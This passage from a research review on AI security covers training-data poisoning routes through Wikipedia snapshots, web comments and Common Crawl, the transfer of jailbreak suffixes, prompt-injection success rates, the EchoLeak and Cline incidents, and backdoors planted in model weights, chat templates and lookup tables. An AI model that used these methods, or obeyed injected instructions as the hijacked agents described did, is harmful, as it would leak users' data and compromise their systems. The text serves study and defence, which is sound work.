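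The check stops the attack but also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Many people prefer to keep the extra pictures, so LAION's maintainers made the hashes optional. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

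### Edits to Wikipedia

Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download one of its regular snapshots instead of reading the live site. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but if a false edit is online when Wikipedia copies the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

Using 18 months of public edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get false content into the Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves. They think shares this large are unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But an attacker who wanted only 250 articles would need about 0.004% of the roughly 6.5 million on English Wikipedia at the time.

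Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They calculated that a day's delay would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

How much of a training set this would affect depends on how much of the set comes from Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia makes up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset, which implies that about 4% of Dolma comes from Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. Counting tokens instead of documents could explain some of the difference, but the estimates are too far apart to use either as a general figure.

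### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most public pretraining datasets come largely from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues asked whether someone who owns no websites could get text into such a dataset by posting comments. They call their method HALFLIFE. It multiplies the chances of passing each stage between the web page and the finished dataset:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

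Researchers scanned 181,857 web pages from a late 2025 crawl. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced comments with poisoned questions and answers, then processed the copies with the public tools used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
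| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, so the chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset takes about 190,000 attempts. That count includes the 96.6% of pages without comments, where the attacker would post nothing, so the attacker would have to make about 6,300 posts.

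The poison had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with poisoned comments. They also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment rarely changes the result.

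The 3.4% probably overstates the share of pages a stranger could post on. It counts pages that display comments, and in a separate count only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) had a form that required no account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments. Graf and colleagues could not measure this loss because they posted only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones. However, an attacker would choose pages selectively, and could avoid much of the loss at the language filter by posting only on English pages.

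Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 to show that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. But an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section to reach 0.13%. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Advertisements turned out not to work as a way to insert poison. Like comments, they let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction cannot read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but a manual check found only automatic topic suggestions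 and stray code, not text written by advertisers.

### From 250 documents to 250 comments

Graf and colleagues take their target of 250 comments from Souly and colleagues' experiment, which used 250 poisoned documents. But the comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 in the experiment's documents. Matching that total would take about 8,400 comments that end up in the training data, which means posting on about 210,000 pages with comments.

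Short comments might still be enough if the attack mainly depends on how many times the trigger appears in the training data, but not if it requires long stretches of gibberish. Each comment is also on a page of unrelated text, whereas the experiment's documents were mostly poison.

Survival also depends on the type of poison. The 5.5% rate is for fluent questions and answers, and pages with a block of random characters might survive less often. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 250 to 300 pages for each of four types of poison.

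| Poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but they can't create a backdoor without the trigger. Rewriting would therefore have removed nearly all of the backdoor poison, the kind for which 250 documents were enough. It left about two thirds of the biased claims, but Graf and colleagues' training runs used 260,000 poisoned tokens to shift the smallest model's preference, and supplying that many would take about 5,200 comments. The estimate of 190,000 attempts combines the survival rate of one kind of poison with the number of documents needed for another.

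### Poison already in public archives

Some people who object to AI training have begun using tools that publish text meant to disrupt it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of these tools into public datasets. One tool, Poison Fountain, sends web crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. Others, known as tarpits, waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of machine-generated pages.

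In Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 different documents from three sites run by the tools' developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest were tarpit pages, which are mostly nonsense and have no trigger or specific aim. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked did not appear in the archives.

They then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. The two crawls they checked had captured 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and one of these was among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed, a rate that would let through about one of the 36 pages. A single page is weak evidence, but the match suggests that a simulated pipeline can give a realistic estimate of what gets into a finished dataset.

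The filters did not screen for accuracy. Two thirds of the Poison Fountain code that the researchers checked by hand had errors, but 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's developers collected code from GitHub and not from web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to GitHub. Three public pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. The pipelines that removed most of this text also removed nearly all genuine technical documentation, because of its format.

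In a test with a rebuilt tarpit, a small change to the page format raised the share of pages that survived the FineWeb pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. Poisoned examples from three published attacks passed the filters about as often as clean versions of the same examples. The researchers did not train models on the material, so they could not tell whether it would do damage.

### What developers disclose

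Commercial developers also use Common Crawl, but they publish little about how. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, developers using the official template summarize the top 10% of the domain names they collected from, ranked by amount of content.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, pages collected by Anthropic's own crawler up to July 2026, licensed data, user conversations and AI-generated text. For the question about domains, Anthropic lists types of site, such as technical documentation and reference sites, and endings such as ".com" and ".org". It describes its removal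 of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its data-cleaning methods in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.5 on text from Common Crawl and applied quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering to public datasets. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also lists its own crawler and unnamed partners as data sources. In these descriptions, neither company gives the share of pages that each filter removes or says whether any filter is meant to detect poison.

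Companies disclosed even less in 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the GPT-5 and Google Gemini 3 model cards for describing their training data only very briefly. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since collected 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It gave Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency and GPT-6 Astra a C+, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. Two small models from the French company Pleias, which share a summary, got an A+ on both measures, so fuller disclosure is possible. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026.

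Outsiders lack several details they would need to repeat Graf and colleagues' calculation for a commercial model. If the developer strips comments from web pages, the chance of inclusion falls to almost zero. If it repeats favoured sources several times during training, any poison in them is multiplied. Anthropic uses AI-generated text but does not disclose whether that includes rewritten web pages. Rewriting would remove most gibberish but leave many false claims. Even among the public pipelines, the survival rate of the same Poison Fountain text differed about 500-fold, so the 5.5% measured with Dolma 3's filters could be far too high or too low for a commercial developer's filters.

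## Tests of altered inputs against deployed systems

Anyone with an account can try an altered input on a commercial model, so researchers have tested these attacks on deployed systems much more often than poisoning. The first large tests used inputs that were developed on small open models and then transferred to commercial chatbots.

### Suffixes prepared on small models

Zou and colleagues used their gradient search on two Vicuna chatbots, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to find a single suffix that worked for 25 harmful requests on both models. They ran the search twice, and a third time with two Guanaco chatbots of the same sizes added. In 2023 they tried the three resulting suffixes, and a fourth made by joining them, on five commercial models using 388 requests. The last column of the table counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

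| Target | No suffix | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | All three joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

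The suffixes were developed without using these models, but they worked on hundreds of requests to GPT-3.5 and on eight to Claude 2. Another Claude model from the same company was more than 20 times as vulnerable as Claude 2. Joining the suffixes together nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the longer input and replied with a request for clarification.

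PaLM 2's figures are not directly comparable with the others. Its answers varied between tries, so Zou and colleagues checked eight answers and counted a success if any complied. For the other targets, they chose settings meant to make answers repeatable.

### Why a suffix might transfer

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why their suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models, since a model that imitates another may pick up some of its weaknesses. In another test, suffixes prepared on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success against a group of commercial models. This result supports the explanation only weakly, because the average covers several companies' models, not just Claude.

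The models may also have learned the same fragile patterns from similar web text, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer between image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the cause in the models' internal activity, which tends to follow a characteristic pattern when a chatbot refuses a request. Suffixes that pushed a model's activity further from this pattern were more likely to transfer, while similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would work on both. If several models represent refusal in a similar way, a suffix that works on one has a fair chance of working on another.

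A long search can also make a suffix work less well on other models. Zou and colleagues ran their search for 500 steps. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the suffix kept improving on the models used to prepare it. The later steps were probably exploiting quirks that only those models had.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open chatbots. Like Zou and colleagues, they got suffixes to transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Results varied among the open models, and on three of them, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Suffixes prepared on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot did not work on the 13-billion-parameter one, or vice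 versa. Because these two models share a developer, a design and a training method, this failure suggests that a small model's weak points are not a good guide to a larger one's.

The models that resisted had all been through preference training. Meade and colleagues found them hard to attack even with suffixes optimised directly on them. Three such suffixes raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Other chatbots, including Vicuna, had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. They refused most harmful requests in ordinary tests, but suffixes quickly overcame their refusals.

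Zou and colleagues had reported a much higher success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, 84% for requests the search had not seen. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Meade and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful, and they considered the earlier method of looking for set phrases unreliable. The results also depend on chance. When they ran three searches on both Llama 2 chatbots together, two produced suffixes that got no harmful answers from either chatbot.

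Image attacks have transferred even less. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, and an attacker can alter a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 such models and found it very difficult to make a picture that worked across many of them. Attacks transferred partially between models that started from identical parameters and differed only in some later training. They failed to transfer when one model was trained in a single stage and the other in two, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on how a model feeds visual information to its language part.

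One explanation the study offers is that a picture gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10 to the power 362,500. With so many options, the search can easily find a picture that exploits the details of one model and has no effect on another.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer more recently, in a study of how much computing power attacks use. They took suffixes prepared on a Qwen2.5 chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one. The search succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model, but its suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests to the larger one. That rate levelled off early, so more computing power would not have helped. (In describing the set-up, they name a different source model,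 an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, so the sixteenfold difference in size between the models is less certain than the 15%.) Still, per unit of computing power, the transferred attack gained nearly four times as much success as a direct gradient search on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot.

A 15 per cent success rate is poor for someone who needs an answer to one particular request, but enough for someone with many requests who does not care which of them work.

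### Jailbreaks in plain language

Zou and colleagues also took the requests on which every suffix had failed against GPT-3.5, and one of them reworded each by hand in at most 30 seconds. Together with the suffix, the new wording brought the success rate close to 100%. Claude 2, which had resisted almost every attack, complied with one request after a word game introduced substitutes for the request's key terms.

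Professional testers of commercial systems mostly work this way, because they cannot compute gradients on a model whose parameters are secret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding one in every system it had tested, though some newer systems took much more effort. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

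Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not a determined group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds until the company blocks it, so the institute's figure measures only how much expert work the first success takes.

Companies now rely heavily on classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. The company had set its cybersecurity classifiers with a wide safety margin, so they also block some harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same finding, again with a wider margin than the company wants to keep. Both findings concern only the most severe kind of jailbreak and do not rule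 out lesser ones.

A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary testing is weaker evidence, because Meade and colleagues' imitation-trained chatbots refused most harmful requests until someone added a suffix. The same caution applies to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model that responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

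### A public contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test of AI agents so far, a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and others. Participants attacked 22 advanced models in 44 realistic settings, trying to make them leak private data or carry out forbidden payments, for example. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

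That is a success rate of only about 3%, but attackers could keep trying. When the organisers collected the best attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the models they tested broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks also transferred well between models, unlike the suffixes in Meade and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that persuasive text works through its meaning, which every capable model has learned to interpret, while a string of odd tokens works through details that differ between models.

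The organisers found little correlation between a model's size or ability and its resistance to attack. In the jailbreak comparisons across open model families, the training method also often mattered more than the number of parameters.

### Prompt injection in companies' own tests

Since the contest, companies have used similar attacks to test new models before release. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, broken down by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. These safeguards are detectors that run alongside the model and try to catch injected instructions.

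The next table combines two reports by VentureBeat on models from 2026. In the graphical-use rows, the agent operated a computer through its screen, as a person does. The browser figures are shares of single attempts.

| Model | Task | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical use | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical use | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
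| Opus 4.6 | Graphical use | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Off | 1 | 50.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | On | 1 | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser | Off | 1 | 5.9% |

Opus 4.6 was impossible to hijack on some tasks and easy to hijack on others, so a single headline rate for a model is nearly meaningless. Safeguards made a modest difference for Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts and a very large one for Opus 4.8 on single attempts, but the tasks and counting methods differ too much to show how much the safeguards themselves had improved.

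The number of attempts affects an attack's success rate as much as the task does. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% within 100. The measured rate rose more slowly because attacks succeeded on the easy cases first. In the cases that had withstood ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time. A single-attempt rate therefore makes the model look far safer than it is against an attacker who can try repeatedly, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent overstates how often that attacker will eventually succeed. Rival models from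 Google and OpenAI did worse in the same benchmark, with rates as high as 92%.

Repeating a prompt injection attempt takes an attacker little effort. Someone who hides instructions on a popular web page makes a new attempt whenever an agent visits it. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 0.5% for attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. At that rate, a thousand visits would produce about five successes, if the attack were as effective as those in the test.

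Results have improved quickly since then. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 in the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 then became Anthropic's most robust model to that date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant than Opus 5, but its system card claims only similar or better results on every prompt-injection test reported. According to the card, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

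None of the attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in 20. They are not a random sample, since real attackers will look for whatever the test left out. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

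The kind of attacker used in a test matters for the same reason. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has only one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks through connectors, the links between the model and services such as email. A model can learn to resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that tested 12 published defences, whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. Companies' figures are therefore the best evidence when the attackers could adapt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things.

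Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 against adaptive attackers. Pogorelec reports that the small model largely matched the company's most advanced ones in coding and computer use. It did less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use. Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of the malicious computer-use requests, more than either larger model and up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. A year of better training evidently improved these scores more than a larger model would have.

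Resisting injected instructions and refusing a malicious user are separate skills. Opus 5.5 resisted injected instructions at least as well as its predecessor, but in Anthropic's agent tests without extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

### What the optimised strings predicted

Optimised strings now play a small part in the attacks that work on commercial systems. The institute's experts and the contest's participants relied mainly on ordinary language, and most injections hidden in web pages and emails are also written in it. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that even on open models, where a gradient search is possible, rewriting a request succeeded more often than the search and needed far less computing power.

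Small-model research on suffixes showed in 2023 that safety training had taught chatbots to refuse requests in their usual form without removing their ability to answer, and that a search could find a way around the refusal. This was its most important finding, and later jailbreaks rely on the same weakness. The research also showed that success rates keep rising as an attacker puts in more effort, which the contest results and the companies' figures both support.

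It was much less useful for predicting success rates. One suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, but that result could not show whether the rate on a commercial chatbot would be 2% or 87%. Trends with model size in a gradient attack are also little help in predicting how well an attacker will do with a convincing email. A suffix search essentially looks for a blind spot, whereas prompt injection exploits the model's skill at following instructions. More capable models may be better at recognizing whose instructions to follow, but their mistakes can also do more damage.

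The experiments on image classifiers are even further removed from attacks on agents, because an attacker doesn't need invisible changes to hijack an agent. Visible text can work as long as no person reads the page before the agent does.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and send private data out through a link that loaded automatically, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said that no customers had been affected.

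In February 2026, an attack reached users of Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's makers had set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports filed on its public GitHub page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could take over this agent by putting instructions in the title of a report, and could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week after he made this public, someone published an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the makers withdrew it. According to Khan, the attacker had found his demonstration and used it against Cline. The added agent was legitimate software, so it did little harm, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something much worse.

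In both cases, an agent read text from a stranger, had access to something valuable and could act without asking anyone. Neither attack needed an optimised string or practice on a small model.

Altered inputs are now a demonstrated threat to real products. In 2014 the threat could reasonably be called mostly speculative, since nearly all the evidence came from classifiers in laboratories. Since then, testers have repeatedly broken the safeguards of commercial models, companies have published success rates for attacks on their own products, and at least one injection has put unwanted software on thousands of computers. It is still unclear how often such attacks happen and how much they harm their victims, because a successful injection can look like an agent's ordinary mistake and companies have little reason to report one. The best-defended agents of late 2026 are much harder to hijack than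 those of a year earlier, but many businesses run older or cheaper models with fewer safeguards.

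## Reported poisoning of models in use, and the limits of detection

Altered inputs have already put unwanted software on users' computers. To document a case of data poisoning as completely, investigators would need evidence that the poison was in a model's training data, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that the change harmed users. In most reported cases, there is evidence only that the poison was in the training data, or the model behaved oddly and nobody has traced the cause.

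### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that have published about 3.6 million articles. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots on the network's false claims and reported the results in March 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by filling the web with text for them to train on or find through search.

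Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions they had chosen themselves, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, in answers to narrow questions on matters that reputable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids, and conclude that chatbots cite these sites because searches find no better sources.

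This weakens the case that the training data was poisoned but does not rule it out. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim backed it with a Pravda link. The other 17 could have come from other websites, the wording of the question or training. Alyukov and colleagues also argue that successful grooming would have affected many kinds of question, not just narrow ones. But poisoned training data should also have the most effect on obscure subjects, so the pattern fits both explanations. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish the two.

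Later studies suggest that material from sources hostile states own or influence reaches AI assistants' answers mainly through search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. A citation shows what an assistant retrieved, but not what it learned in training or whether the answer endorsed the source.

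The rate of false answers depends heavily on the questions. The Global Disinformation Index, a monitoring group, chose topics with little mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). These figures don't measure how often ordinary users see propaganda.

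Demos considers it a form of poisoning to place false articles on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. This does not change the model, however, and a company can stop the effect by blocking the site. These studies show that users can receive false information, but not that it came from training.

### Propaganda in training data

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the number of articles in Common Crawl from the Pravda network's English-language site grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages.

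To test whether a model had learned such material, the researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so they could not test those. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that told a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Text from a Chinese network was even less likely to reach the model, because the network's pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive had saved empty pages.

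The RT result is good evidence that a very large model was trained on a piece of propaganda. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the story when someone asks about Ukraine, or that RT wrote it for AI systems rather than for people. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models goes further than its evidence supports.

There is evidence that ordinary state news affects models' answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents (3.1 million) in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from such news, commercial models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

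Waight and colleagues then trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on more of this news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Nine people also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. The gap between the two languages grew with model size.

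This is the strongest evidence in this section that biased text has changed deployed models through training. The link to commercial models is indirect, because Chinese and English training texts differ in many ways besides the amount of state news. The state controls the news to influence its citizens, not to sabotage models, but models learn from it along with the rest of their training text.

### Jailbreaks posted online and campaigns against crawlers

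Some people suspect that jailbreaks posted online have ended up in training data and weakened newer models. In July 2025, users reported that xAI's Grok 4 dropped its restrictions when a message contained the online name of Pliny the Liberator, who has published many jailbreaks. Training is a plausible cause, since a model trained on enough of those posts might associate the name with compliance. But Grok can also search the web and the social network X, where Pliny posts, and could have found the jailbreaks there. To settle the question, xAI would have to repeat the test without search and look for the posts in its training data.

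Other campaigns openly target model training. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described activists who hope to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found very little material of this kind in the public archives they searched and did not test whether it harms a model.

### Tampered model files

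Someone who distributes a model can alter it directly, without getting poisoned data past a developer's filters. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a version of the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that it had edited to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded PoisonGPT under a name that closely resembled the original developer's.

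More recent demonstrations have targeted programmers. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an open coding model trained to add backdoors to some of the code it writes. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to put a backdoor into each of five open models, which behaved normally except in the chosen context. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that in July 2026 a researcher spent less than $100 to plant a backdoor in a model that could run code remotely or steal data.

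An attacker may not need to change the parameters. Many model files include a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation before the model reads it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the template so that it added hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Someone who inspected only the parameters would find nothing wrong. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes their tests of the attack on 18 models from seven families.

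The same group later attacked a new component in *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which the company Pillar Security publicised in October. Some recent models store learned values in a large table. As the model reads, it looks up the entry e for the last few tokens and adds roughly

αWe

to its internal state, where W is a matrix and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the addition. The attack changes the table, or the parameters that process what comes out of it, and leaves the rest of the model alone.

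Fogel and colleagues first tried this on a model with 14.2 million parameters that chose between five tools. The trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the looked-up values with clean ones, the rate fell to 0.15%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the table. They then changed 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The trigger made this model comply with 47.8% of 115 harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without the trigger. Each request also contained a jailbreak, which rarely worked on its own.

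The method also worked on the second model, which is about 12,000 times larger than the first. Making a model ignore its safety training is a different task from making it choose the wrong tool, so the lower success rate doesn't show that size gave any protection.

Fogel and colleagues also provide a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. In their test, it accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one. The check protects against tampering after a model's release, but not against a dishonest publisher.

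All these cases are demonstrations by researchers or security companies, and none documents a malicious attack on users. Fogel and colleagues do not claim that anyone has exploited BadEngram in a real product. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from ordinary malware hidden in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Existing malware scanners can look for this kind of malware, but they can't detect a behaviour stored in the model's parameters.

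None of the cases of poisoned data or tampered files described here involves a confirmed backdoor that entered a leading commercial model through web pages. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to find such a backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger

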